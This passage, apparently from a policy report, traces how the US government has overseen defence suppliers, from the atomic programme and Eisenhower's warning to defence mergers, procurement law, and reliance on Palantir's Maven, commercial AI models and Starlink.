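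Companies still ran the plants under contract. General Electric, for example, took over the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington state from DuPont in 1946. Because the government owned the reactors, it could change the operator and keep the plant, which it cannot do with Lockheed Martin and the F-35. The commission also gave civilians physical control of the bombs. Truman refused to hand them to the armed forces in 1948, though the military gained custody of most of the stockpile during the 1950s.

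The Act also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", whereas most committees have to ask a department for information. Every bill on atomic energy went to the committee. Its members presented the same bill to both chambers and usually served on the conference that settled any differences. From 1954 the commission needed the committee's authorisation for new plants, and from 1963 for its whole budget.

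These powers allowed some very effective oversight. The committee's hearings in 1957 gave the public much of its early information about radioactive fallout. In 1960 its members toured NATO bases with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. They saw allied aircraft ready to take off with American nuclear bombs, guarded by a single American sentry. They pressed for better safeguards, and in 1962 President Kennedy ordered electronic locks for the nuclear weapons in Europe. An ordinary committee would probably have had neither the access to see the problem nor an expert who could suggest a remedy.

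The committee was much less willing to question whether the country needed more weapons. In 1949 the commission's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, opposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, and most of the commissioners agreed. The committee's chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, lobbied Truman to go ahead, and Truman did so in January 1950. Committee members also pushed for a nuclear-powered bomber, which had cost about $1 billion and produced no working aircraft when Kennedy cancelled it in 1961. *Government of the Atom* (Green and Rosenthal, 1963) describes a committee that made policy itself, often more ambitiously than the commission it was supposed to supervise.

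Because of secrecy, few members of Congress outside the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had the information to challenge it, and a member who wanted to influence atomic policy had good reason to protect the committee's authority. Critics also complained that the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress split up the commission in 1974 and abolished the committee in 1977.

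Public ownership kept companies from controlling a decisive technology, but it did not restrain the programme. The American stockpile grew from about 1,200 nuclear weapons in 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1960. The Nye Committee's minority had predicted that government plants would create their own pressure for production. This growth supports that prediction, although fear of the Soviet Union would have produced a large stockpile under any form of ownership.

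### Eisenhower's farewell address

Eisenhower gave his farewell address on 17 January 1961, three days before leaving office. He expected the conflict with communism to be long and warned against the belief that a spectacular and costly project could end it. He wanted the country to balance military needs against the civilian economy, and present needs against future ones.

He then described two new threats to that balance. The first came from the permanent arms industry, which he thought necessary. Three and a half million people worked directly in defence, and the country spent more on military security each year than all its corporations earned in net income, according to the National Archives' *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*. Every city and state felt the influence of this combination of armed forces and industry. He therefore warned against "unwarranted influence,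 whether sought or unsought", by what he called the military-industrial complex. Unsought influence could grow without a conspiracy because so many people depended on military spending. His remedy was "an alert and knowledgeable citizenry".

The second threat came from research, which had become so expensive that the government paid for a growing share of it. Eisenhower feared that federal money would come to dominate universities, where contracts were replacing curiosity as the reason for research. He also feared that a "scientific-technological elite" might control government policy. Officials who could not judge a technology might have to accept the advice of the people who wanted to build it. Herbert York, who had directed research at the Pentagon, later asked Eisenhower whom he had in mind. Eisenhower named Edward Teller, the chief advocate of the hydrogen bomb, and the rocket engineer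 Wernher von Braun.

News reports merged the two warnings from the start. *Eisenhower cautions against 'Military-Industrial Complex' in farewell address* (Eaton, 1961), a wire report from the evening of the speech, referred to a single "military-scientific industrial elite". The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Competition or public ownership can weaken a supplier, but a government that owns a laboratory may still depend on the judgement of its scientists, as the atomic programme showed.

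Eisenhower had recent experience of both problems. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, Air Force officers and contractors persuaded sympathetic members of Congress that the country was falling behind in missiles. As Greenwalt recounts, spy planes and satellites had shown by the end of Eisenhower's presidency that this "missile gap" did not exist, but he kept the evidence secret, so Congress and the public debated missile spending without it.

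Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The "Military-Industrial Complex" Myth* (2004) objects to using Eisenhower's address as an attack on arms makers, since he said the country needed them. Others point out that his reliance on nuclear weapons helped build the complex he warned about. The most common criticism, that he left out Congress, comes from both Responsible Statecraft's *Time to Retire the Phrase 'Military Industrial Complex'*, which is hostile to the arms industry, and Greenwalt, who is hostile to the rules that followed. Greenwalt also repeats a story that Eisenhower cut the word "congressional" from the phrase to avoid offending members of Congress, but James Ledbetter, in *Unwarranted Influence* (2011), found no evidence for this.

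### Whether Congress kept control

One reply to Eisenhower is that Congress has repeatedly cut the military budget against the wishes of the Pentagon and its suppliers. Hot Air's *Trump, Ike, and the myth of the military-industrial complex* (2020) cites the reductions after the Vietnam War and after the Cold War. Military spending fell from about 9 percent of national output in 1968 to less than 5 percent a decade later, which an industry that could dictate the budget would have prevented. The article also cites the drop from 107 major defence firms to five by the end of the 1990s, but this is weaker evidence because many of those firms merged and the survivors faced less competition.

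Individual weapons can remain very hard to cancel even when the total budget falls. The Fiscal Times' *Beware the Military-Industrial-Congressional Complex* cites a defence analyst who said that members of Congress, even those otherwise sceptical of military spending, defend programmes that provide jobs at home. Political scientists call the alliance between a military service, its contractors and the relevant congressional committees an iron triangle. Each gains from a programme, while its cost is spread over all taxpayers.

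Researchers have tested part of this theory by comparing congressional votes with the military money that reaches each member's state or district. Richard Fleisher (1985) studied Senate votes on the B-1 bomber, and James Lindsay (1990) studied votes on nuclear weapons programmes. Both found that a member's general political views predicted votes much better than local contracts did. Kenneth Mayer, in *The Political Economy of Defense Contracting* (1991), found little sign that the Pentagon used contracts to buy votes, though members fought hard to keep existing production lines open. Rebecca Thorpe, in *The American Warfare State* (2014), found a stronger effect in places with few other large employers, where representatives were more likely to support military spending.

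These studies count against the idea that contractors simply buy majorities, but they probably underestimate the effect of contracts. The B-1's manufacturer had suppliers in 48 states, so nearly every senator had some local interest in the bomber, and comparing senators could not measure the effect of that shared interest. Decades of military employment at home may also shape a member's general views. Roll-call votes also do not capture decisions that committees make earlier.

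### The law on truthful cost data

In the late 1950s, GAO auditors found that many companies had overcharged the Pentagon by withholding what they knew about their costs. The Nye Committee had found the same problem in the shipyards. Renegotiation still existed, but it came after the work was done and did little to help the official negotiating a particular contract. Congress let it lapse in 1976.

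The Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962 required companies negotiating government contracts above $100,000 to disclose their cost data and certify that the data were accurate, complete and current on the day the two sides agreed on a price. If the data were not, the government could reduce the price later. The law exempted contracts with adequate price competition and commercial products with an established market price, because officials could compare those prices themselves.

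Suppose the army wants 100 radios from the only company that makes them. The company shows that each radio costs $10,000 to make: $6,000 for parts, $2,000 for labour and $2,000 for overhead. The two sides add a 10 percent profit and agree on $11,000 per radio, or $1.1 million in total. An auditor later discovers that a week before the agreement, a supplier had offered the company the same parts for $5,000. At that price, each radio would have cost $9,000 to make and the army would have paid $9,900. The government can therefore recover $1,100 per radio, or $110,000 in total.

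The company must disclose facts, but it doesn't have to predict the future correctly. If it discloses its labour records honestly and its workers then become faster than expected, it keeps the saving on that contract. But the lower labour cost becomes part of the data for the next contract and reduces the price. Since profit is usually a percentage of cost, a company that expects more orders has little reason to cut its costs.

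The law also did not say how a company should divide its overhead among contracts. Shipbuilders had exploited the lack of such rules in the 1930s. In 1970 Congress used a renewal of the Defense Production Act to create the Cost Accounting Standards Board, which set common rules for dividing overhead. To comply, companies needed accounting systems that few civilian customers would ask for.

Greenwalt argues that such requirements kept new firms out and so protected the suppliers Eisenhower had warned about. He makes the same complaint about the planning and budgeting system that Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, introduced in 1961. The system put all the services' programmes into one multi-year plan. This gave civilian officials more control over the generals, but Greenwalt says it also made programmes harder to cancel. He contrasts work under these rules with that of the 1950s,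 when companies developed missiles, satellites and nuclear submarines in less than five years.

Some evidence supports the claim about new firms. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed people at AI companies and concluded that defence contract law was among the largest obstacles to working with the Pentagon. But Greenwalt's account of the 1950s leaves out cost overruns. Merton Peck and Frederic Scherer, in *The Weapons Acquisition Process* (1962), studied 12 weapons programmes of that period and found that development cost on average more than three times the original estimate. Congress had good reason to want better estimates, even if the rules also helped companies that already knew how to follow them.

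### The independent testing office

Until 1983 the armed services tested their own weapons and reported the results to officials who wanted to buy the weapons. Developmental tests, often held with the manufacturer's engineers present, show whether a weapon meets its technical specifications, but even accurate results can reveal little about how it performs in combat. Operational tests show whether ordinary troops can use it under realistic conditions, and a bad result could endanger a programme on which officers had built their careers.

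In 1983 Congress created a director of operational test and evaluation, a civilian whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. The director approves the plans for operational tests of major weapons and reports the results to the defence secretary and Congress. The secretary can comment on the report but cannot withhold it from Congress. A programme may not move beyond low-rate production until the director has reported whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon works. The Pentagon had opposed the new office and did not fill the post until 1985.

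The army began buying the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun on a tank chassis, before it had finished realistic tests. After the gun performed poorly against aircraft in 1985, the defence secretary cancelled the programme, which had cost about $1.8 billion. Around the same time James Burton, an Air Force colonel, objected that the army was testing the Bradley armoured vehicle with water in its fuel tanks and dummy ammunition, so it could not burn or explode as it might in battle. In 1986 Congress required realistic tests of this kind before full production.

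The office, whose staff the Pentagon cut sharply in 2025, gave Congress information that did not depend on the programme's own managers. But the rule against early full-rate production has a weakness, because "low-rate" production can continue for years, as it did with the F-35.

### The procurement scandals of the 1980s

Military spending rose quickly under President Reagan, and so did complaints about prices. In 1983 newspapers reported that the Navy had paid $435 for a hammer. Much of that price came from the supplier's accounting, which divided engineering and overhead costs equally among the items in an order, so a simple tool was assigned the same share as a complicated component. The total bill may have been reasonable, but officials had been approving prices for individual items that no buyer could defend.

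Congress responded in 1984 with the Competition in Contracting Act. Agencies now had to use full and open competition unless they could justify one of seven exceptions, such as urgency or having only one suitable supplier. The law also usually required an agency to suspend a contract if a losing bidder protested to GAO in time, until GAO gave its opinion. The Reagan administration argued that this gave an officer of Congress power over the executive, and told agencies to ignore the suspension requirement. It gave way after a court ruled against it and members of Congress threatened to cut the Justice Department's funding.

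In 1986 Congress strengthened the False Claims Act, a Civil War law against fraud on the government. A company that made false claims would owe three times the damage. An employee who sued on the government's behalf could receive 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered, and the law protected such employees from retaliation. The Truman Committee had relied on workers willing to report defective engines and steel, and the strengthened law gave such workers a legal procedure and a reason to take the risk.

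That year the FBI and Navy investigators also began an inquiry called Operation Ill Wind. Competition had made confidential information about rival bids valuable, and the investigators discovered that consultants had been bribing Pentagon officials for it and selling it to contractors. More than 60 companies and individuals were convicted, including Melvyn Paisley, a former assistant secretary of the Navy who had once worked for Boeing. A 1988 law prohibited officials from disclosing bids and limited their job discussions with companies competing for contracts they were handling.

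In its final report in 1986, a commission led by David Packard, a founder of Hewlett-Packard and former deputy defence secretary, blamed much of the waste in defence procurement on confused responsibilities and too many rules. It did not consider fraud the main problem. Congress created a senior civilian post for procurement, as the commission advised, and the Pentagon shortened the chain of command above programme managers. The commission also urged the Pentagon to buy more ordinary commercial products instead of designing its own, but Congress did not rewrite the law to encourage this until the 1990s.

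## Mergers and lighter contract rules, 1990 to 2022

The Packard commission had urged the Pentagon to run its purchasing more like a business. Its advice became policy in the 1990s, when the end of the Cold War also left arms makers short of orders. Officials encouraged the companies to merge, Congress exempted many purchases from the controls it had built up since 1962, and the Pentagon lost half of the staff who managed its contracts. Critics often blame these changes together for high prices, a loss of technical knowledge inside government and weaker oversight. Each effect needs its own evidence, and the evidence on prices is the most disputed.

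### The mergers after 1993

In 1993 the defence secretary, Les Aspin, and his deputy, William Perry, invited 20 to 25 industry leaders to dinner. Perry showed them a graph suggesting that the shrinking budget could not support them all. He encouraged them to merge and offered to reimburse some of their restructuring costs, a policy that became known as "payoffs for layoffs" (Mullins, 2025, *The Myths of the Last Supper*). The reasoning was that two half-empty factories cost more to run than a full one, and the government was paying for the empty space through the overhead in its contracts.

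Northrop bought Grumman in 1994, and Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta the next year. In 1997 Boeing took over McDonnell Douglas, and Raytheon bought Hughes Aircraft and the defence business of Texas Instruments. According to the Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022), the number of aerospace and defence prime contractors fell from 51 to five: Lockheed Martin, Boeing, Raytheon, General Dynamics and Northrop Grumman. Some of the 51 had been divisions of commercial companies such as IBM and Ford, which sold them and kept their civilian businesses.

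Mullins argues that the companies would have merged without the dinner. Military budgets had been falling since the mid-1980s, and an official in the first Bush administration had already told executives in 1992 that mergers were inevitable. One study she cites found that defence mergers followed mergers in the wider economy more closely than they followed military spending. The supplier base had also shrunk during Reagan's military build-up. By one estimate, the number of companies supplying the Pentagon in key sectors fell from 118,489 in 1982 to 38,007 in 1987.

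This is good evidence that the industry would have shrunk, but it does not show by how much. The Pentagon was the main customer for most of the merging businesses, and antitrust officials took its views seriously. Mullins accepts that the Pentagon's encouragement may have sped up the mergers and helped some of them escape antitrust challenges they deserved. Congress had no vote on any of these deals.

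### The merger the government stopped

In July 1997 Lockheed Martin agreed to buy Northrop Grumman. The two companies competed in some products, but Northrop also made electronics that Lockheed's rivals needed for their aircraft and ships. A company that makes such a component can refuse to sell it to other bidders, charge them more for it, or learn confidential details of their designs. In March 1998 the Justice Department sued to block the purchase, the largest merger that federal officials had ever challenged. It argued that the military would lose competition and innovation in radar, sonar and other systems (Justice Department, 1998).

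Lockheed offered to sell businesses worth up to $1 billion so that it could merge with Northrop. The companies said they would together supply less than a quarter of the defence electronics the government bought, according to CNN's *Lockheed calls off merger* (1998). The Los Angeles Times (1998) reported that officials wanted Lockheed to sell nearly all of Northrop's defence electronics, the main attraction of the deal. The companies abandoned the merger in July 1998. In *Statement of Joel I. Klein, Assistant Attorney General for Antitrust* (Klein, 1998), the Justice Department's head of antitrust thanked the Pentagon for helping to investigate and litigate the case.

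The government could therefore still refuse its largest supplier when the two departments agreed. But it had acted late, when four firms already controlled most weapons sales and defence research, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suit Filed to Stop Merger of Defense Giants*. Antitrust officials took the same approach in 2022, when Lockheed Martin wanted to buy Aerojet Rocketdyne, whose rocket motors rival missile makers also used. Lockheed dropped the deal after the Federal Trade Commission sued, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Promoting Defense Industry Competition for National Security’s—Not Competition’s—Sake*.

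### Measuring concentration

Antitrust officials measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all the companies' percentage market shares. The index is about 196 for 51 companies with equal shares. For five equal companies, with 20 percent each, it is 5 × 20², or 2,000. For a monopoly, it is 10,000.

Under the current US guidelines, a market above 1,800 on the index is highly concentrated, a threshold that also applied during the mergers of the 1990s. Officials presume that a merger in such a market is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points, although the companies can rebut this, according to the Justice Department's *Guideline 1*. The increase is twice the product of the two companies' market shares, so a merger between firms with 20 and 5 percent adds 200 points. The guidelines date from 2023 and still shaped merger reviews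 in 2026, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026*.

By this measure, the fall from 51 equal companies to five would turn a very competitive market into a highly concentrated one. Real shares are unequal, which raises the index because squaring gives extra weight to the largest companies. The calculation also treats defence as one market with no other suppliers, but the Pentagon buys fuel, cleaning and office supplies as well as missiles. *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement* (Carril and Duggan, 2020) reports that the five largest contractors received only 31.3 percent of the Pentagon's contract spending in 2000, up from 21.7 percent in 1990. The index for all contracts together would therefore be a few hundred points.

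Markets for individual weapons are far more concentrated than that. The table gives the Department of Defense's count of American suppliers and the lowest concentration index possible for each count, which assumes that the suppliers have equal market shares.

| Weapon | Suppliers in 1990 | Suppliers in 1998 | Suppliers in 2020 | Lowest possible index, 1990 | Lowest possible index, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
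| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 | 769 | 3,333 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 | 1,250 | 3,333 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 | 1,250 | 2,500 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1,250 | 5,000 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3,333 | 10,000 |

Even these figures can understate the problem, because once the Pentagon chooses a design, it has only one supplier, as happened with the F-35.

### What the mergers did to contracts and costs

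Carril and Duggan compared markets that the mergers affected to different degrees. They sorted 4.3 million contract actions from 1985 to 2001 into 97 markets, such as guided missiles or aircraft, and focused on the four large mergers of 1994 to 1997. Simply comparing concentrated and competitive markets could mislead, because a company may dominate a market by being better than its rivals. They therefore used the companies' market shares from before each merger to calculate how much the merger would have raised the index if nothing else had changed.

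Before Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta, for example, Martin had about 21 percent of the market for weapons such as guns and Lockheed had almost none, so the merger was expected to raise the index there by about one point. In guided missiles, Lockheed had about 22 percent and Martin about 5 percent, so the expected increase was about 210 points. If mergers change how the government buys, contracts should have changed more for missiles than for guns.

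Carril and Duggan estimate that when two companies with 10 percent of a market each merge, the share of money that officials award without competition, or after receiving only one bid, rises by about 7 percentage points. The average share was 42 percent. The same merger moves about 5 percent of spending from fixed-price contracts, under which the company pays for overruns, to cost-plus contracts, under which the government reimburses the company's costs and adds a fee.

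The blocked Lockheed–Northrop merger helps test whether companies chose to merge in markets where competition was already disappearing. If they did, contracts in the markets where Lockheed and Northrop overlapped should have become less competitive even without the merger. Carril and Duggan found no such change.

Carril and Duggan also found no evidence that the mergers raised the government's costs. Spending fell in the more affected markets relative to the others. In a separate comparison of 194 major weapons programmes, costs at the merged companies rose by an estimated 1 to 2 percent relative to those at other companies, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their preferred explanation is that the Pentagon is often the only customer and will buy again, so a company that overcharges it risks losing future work.

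The result on costs is weaker than the result on competition. The contract records do not include quantities, so lower spending could mean that the Pentagon bought fewer missiles, not that it paid less for each one. The margin of error on the estimate for major programmes includes an increase of more than 10 percent. The estimate also relies on programmes already under way when their contractors merged. Most had a single supplier by then, so the merger would have changed little in the negotiations. Carril and Duggan acknowledge that they could not measure quality or whether larger companies gained more influence over officials.

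Competition has remained limited. From 2012 to 2021, the Pentagon awarded 50 to 58 percent of its contract money competitively. For major weapons and equipment, the rate was usually 15 to 40 percent, according to the Department of Defense.

### The price of spare parts

The best evidence of overcharging comes from spare parts. Two laws, passed in 1994 and 1996, made it easier for the Pentagon to buy commercial products and widened their exemption from the cost-data law. Congress defined commercial products to include goods "of a type" that companies offered to the public, whether or not anyone had bought them. The Air Force used this definition to buy the C-130J, a military transport aircraft with no civilian buyers.

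TransDigm, an American company, grew by acquiring makers of aircraft parts and was the only supplier of many of those parts. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general published an audit of 47 parts that the military had bought from the company between 2015 and 2017. The auditors treated a profit of up to 15 percent of cost as reasonable. TransDigm exceeded this on 46 of the parts, with profits ranging from 17 to 4,451 percent, and earned $16.1 million in excess profit.

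The officials who bought the parts had followed the rules. Nearly all the orders were below $750,000, the threshold at which the cost-data law then applied, so officials usually compared the price with what the government had paid before. That comparison could not reveal an overcharge if the earlier price was also too high. When officials asked for cost data on some of the parts, TransDigm refused in almost every case. It repaid the $16.1 million after a House committee held a hearing in May 2019. A second audit, in 2021, found at least $20.8 million in excess profit on 105 parts, but the company disputed the auditors' method.

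These sums are tiny in a defence budget, and TransDigm is not one of the five large contractors. The audits are therefore consistent with Carril and Duggan, whose records could not have shown the price of an individual part. But they show the limits of the Pentagon's buying power. A sole supplier could charge almost what it liked when officials needed a part and could not find out what it cost to make. Auditors discovered the overcharging because they had the authority to demand records that the buyers could not get.

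### Lost knowledge and the F-35 data

The Pentagon's procurement workforce shrank by half between 1989 and 1999, according to Mullins. These employees checked contractors' prices, and their numbers fell while the contractors were growing larger. Congress pressed for some of the cuts. In 1995 the chairman of the House subcommittee on procurement complained that the department was full of "shoppers and buyers". The House voted to remove a quarter of them, and the final law eliminated 15,000 jobs.

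Outsourcing had similar effects. In 1982 the army hired a Northrop subsidiary to provide food, transport, maintenance and laundry at Fort Eustis in Virginia, because its bid was $13.9 million below the estimate for government employees. The work ended up costing $600,000 more than government employees would have. By then the army had lost the staff who could have taken the work back, so it could not compete for the next contract. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) traces the military's limited capacity to oversee commercial AI to this long move towards private suppliers.

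Officials can make only limited use of their expertise without technical data, such as drawings, repair instructions and software documentation. Under US rules, the party that paid to develop a technology usually gets the stronger rights to its data. A contractor may develop a few components of an aircraft with its own money and the rest with public money. The government can then share most of the data with a rival repair firm, but not the data on those few components, which the firm needs to use the rest. Officials call this "Swiss cheese" data rights, according to the Department of Defense. The law also bars officials from demanding more than the standard rights as a condition of a contract. They can still reward companies that offer more, which works best while several companies are competing.

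When the Pentagon chose Lockheed Martin to build the F-35 in 2001, it left the company in charge of much of the aircraft's support and did not secure all the data it would need to do the work itself. The two later argued over data rights, including those for the software that tracks parts and maintenance. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office recommended that the Pentagon draw up a plan for the aircraft's intellectual property. In 2023 it found that military mechanics still lacked the information to make many repairs, and that the Pentagon had not worked out which data it needed or what the data would cost. That year the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, called the original arrangement "acquisition malpractice". Members of Congress have since proposed laws to give the military a right to repair its equipment.

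Contractors reasonably argue that a company has less reason to invest its own money in designs it expects to hand to competitors, and the Department of Defense accepts that data rights encourage innovation. But the government could have paid for the F-35 data in 2001, when a second company wanted the contract.

### Other transaction agreements

Other transaction agreements are contracts that Congress has exempted from most procurement rules. The Pentagon has been able to use them for research since 1989 and for prototypes since 1994. In 2016 Congress expanded the prototype authority to include later production.

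Suppose the army wants software that predicts when a truck engine will fail. It can publish a short description of the problem and invite brief proposals, without writing a detailed specification. It must seek competition as far as practicable but does not have to follow the full procedures of the Competition in Contracting Act. The project must also meet a condition, usually that a company with little ordinary defence work plays a significant part in it or that private parties pay at least a third of the cost.

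The army and its chosen company then negotiate the terms. The cost-data law, the government's accounting standards and the usual clauses on data rights do not apply automatically, though the two sides can agree to similar terms. A losing bidder cannot bring an ordinary protest to GAO, which considers only whether the army was entitled to use this kind of agreement.

The army can order the software for its whole fleet without a new competition if it chose the company competitively and the company has successfully completed the prototype. The production order can be many times larger than the contract the companies competed for. In 2018 the Pentagon announced a production agreement worth up to $950 million with REAN Cloud, a small computing firm that had worked on a prototype for moving military software to commercial data centres. Officials soon reduced the limit to $65 million, and the software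 company Oracle protested. GAO upheld the protest because the original agreement had not provided for production and the prototype was unfinished. Outside review therefore still covers the Pentagon's authority to make such an agreement, but not whether the price is fair.

The public also learns less about other transaction agreements than about ordinary contracts. For an ordinary contract, a federal database normally shows the supplier, the product and the number of bids. Many of these agreements, however, go through a consortium, a group of companies and universities run by a management firm, and the database may list that firm instead of the company that does the work. In 2020, for example, the government's $1.6 billion agreement for the Novavax coronavirus vaccine went through the management firm Advanced Technology International. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in 2021 that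 the department itself did not have accurate records of the awards it made through consortia. Researchers could hardly repeat Carril and Duggan's study with such data.

Congress has kept some access to information about prototype agreements. The Pentagon must notify the congressional defence committees before making one worth more than $500 million, and GAO can usually examine the records of those above $5 million. Journalists and rival companies have no equivalent right.

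Spending on prototype agreements rose from $1.4 billion in fiscal year 2016 to $3.7 billion in 2018, according to GAO. Spending on other transaction agreements of all kinds more than doubled between 2019 and 2020, to about $16 billion, mostly because of research on vaccines and treatments for Covid-19. The Pentagon spent $420 billion on contracts in 2020, so these agreements were still a small part of its purchases.

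The main argument for lighter contract rules is that they attract companies that would otherwise avoid defence work. The number of companies selling research and development to the Pentagon grew by about 9 percent over ten years, while most other sectors lost suppliers. The Department of Defense attributes some of this growth to the lighter rules, though it did not isolate their effect. Bowne found that AI firms considered the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its usual contracts. They wanted quick awards, negotiable terms and room to change a product as they learned what users needed. Agreements under the lighter rules allow all three.

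Other transaction agreements may therefore reduce supplier concentration while giving officials more freedom from outside scrutiny. That trade-off is reasonable for a small prototype, because a failure costs little and the Pentagon can still choose another company, but it is harder to defend for a large production order, when the supplier may already be difficult to replace. Negotiating is also harder under lighter rules, because officials must judge prices and data rights without the standard clauses. According to Mullins, the procurement workforce grew by 21 percent between 2001 and 2015, while contract spending grew by 43 percent.

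## Renting software, satellites and AI models from technology companies, 2017 to 2026

Since 2017 the Pentagon has rented more and more of its software, satellite service and AI from technology companies. The lighter contract rules made these deals quicker to sign. But neither those rules nor the older laws on prices and competition were written for suppliers whose decisions could affect an ongoing military operation.

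### Project Maven

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Software would mark vehicles, buildings and people in the footage, and analysts would check the results. Google was an early partner, but after thousands of its employees protested, managers told staff in June 2018 that the company would not renew the contract. Toh and Mullins recount that Palantir, which sells software for combining and analysing data, soon took over the work. The protest did not stop the programme, because Maven was still small and another company wanted the contract.

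The project's best-known product is the Maven Smart System, which brings military data together on one map. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. An analyst can pick a possible target, compare the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack from the same screen. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps using the system needed about 20 people to do the work of a targeting staff that had numbered more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. Officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, as Terrill reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026).

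In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract with Palantir, worth up to $480 million, for the Maven Smart System. A year later it raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, told officials to make Maven a programme of record by the end of September, which would give it stable long-term funding in the budget, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). Every US combatant command was already using it, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

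Maven's new status could help Congress oversee it, because a programme in the budget is easier to question or cut than a scattered set of licences. Feinberg also promised rigorous testing and clearer responsibility. But permanent funding makes the system harder to abandon, and outsiders still learn little about it. When DefenseScoop asked how the armed forces were using Maven, Palantir referred the questions to the Pentagon, which declined to answer, citing operational security.

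Toh and Mullins write that Palantir owns the Maven software and licenses it to the military, although taxpayers funded its development. Terrill describes Maven as government property. The government does run the wider project, but the evidence on the software favours Toh and Mullins. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, introduced the software in March 2026 as "Palantir's software-as-a-service product", and the Marine Corps needed a new licence before all its units could use it that October.

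*The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has also treated Maven licences as a commercial product, which exempts them from the law requiring truthful cost data. Palantir sells similar tools to companies for managing supply chains, but few of those customers need software that can handle secret intelligence, so the prices they pay are a poor guide to what Maven should cost. TransDigm overcharged for spare parts when officials had the same difficulty judging a fair price, though nobody has shown that Palantir overcharged for Maven.

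### Who controls each layer

Maven depends on several suppliers at once, and each controls something different.

| Layer | What it does | Main suppliers | Who can change or withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Supplies video, radar, satellite images, intelligence reports and phone locations | The armed forces, intelligence agencies and commercial data brokers | Officials control the military's own feeds; a broker can stop selling |
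| Platform | Combines the data on a map and guides users from detection to strike | Palantir | Palantir can redesign it, or raise the price when a licence ends |
| Models | Recognise objects in images; summarise documents and answer questions | A government mapping agency for many image models; AI companies for language models | The agency can change its own models; a company can change later versions or refuse to renew |
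| Cloud | Stores the data and runs the software | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle | The cloud company, within the terms of its contract |

The government's position is strongest on data, since no company can replace the military's own drones and satellites. It also has some strength in image recognition, because the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has produced its own models. It is weaker on the platform and on language models. An AI developer has less day-to-day control over a model on a classified network than over its public chatbot, because officials must approve each new version. But the military still needs the developer for updates, without which a model soon becomes outdated.

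Vendor lock-in is dependence on one supplier because changing to another would cost too much or take too long. It grows as units connect their data to a system, staff learn to use it and commanders build daily routines around it. About 5,500 marines used Maven in a single month of summer 2026, and the Marine Corps has replaced its manual situation reports with a Maven application. In Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems. Retiring an old system spares analysts a lot of copying between screens, but it also removes a fallback for the military.

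Lock-in was most obvious with language models. According to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), Anthropic's Claude was the only one available on the military's classified systems in February 2026, through a partnership with Palantir. "We were single-threaded on one vendor," the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, later admitted. He said he couldn't just turn on other models because fitting each one into a protected network takes a lot of work. Palantir describes its software as compatible with many models, but this helps little until someone has connected a second one. In October 2026, months after the Pentagon moved to exclude Anthropic, Toh and Mullins still found it unclear whether the military had an adequate replacement.

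Cloud services can be just as hard to leave. Toh and Mullins point to a custom Navy system that can't move off Microsoft's cloud without being rebuilt. GAO lists data rights and weak competition among the problems agencies face when they buy AI, much as it did for the F-35. It also raises a newer problem, that a model's performance may degrade over time. Officials therefore have to keep testing a working product after they accept it.

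### Starlink in Ukraine

No public record shows a Maven supplier cutting off a commander during an operation. The closest case involves Starlink, the satellite internet network owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, publicly asked Musk for the service two days after Russia's full-scale invasion began in February 2022, and terminals arrived within days. Ukrainian soldiers soon relied on them for messages, drone video and artillery targeting. SpaceX donated part of the equipment and service, and the United States, Poland and others paid for the rest. No published contract specified where the service had to work or who could restrict it.

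In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet in occupied Crimea, but they lost their connection near the coast. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) reported that Musk had secretly told engineers to switch off SpaceX's satellite coverage there. Isaacson then corrected this, saying that coverage near Crimea had not been on and that Musk had refused a Ukrainian request to activate it. Musk said he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war, and cited US sanctions on Crimea.

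*Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory from Russia* (Reuters, 2025) cites three people familiar with the order, who said Musk told an engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson during Ukraine's counteroffensive in late September 2022. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Ukrainian troops lost their drone video, and a Ukrainian military official said an attempt to surround Russian forces stalled as a result. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. In October 2022, about 1,300 more terminals went offline because of a funding problem, according to CNN.

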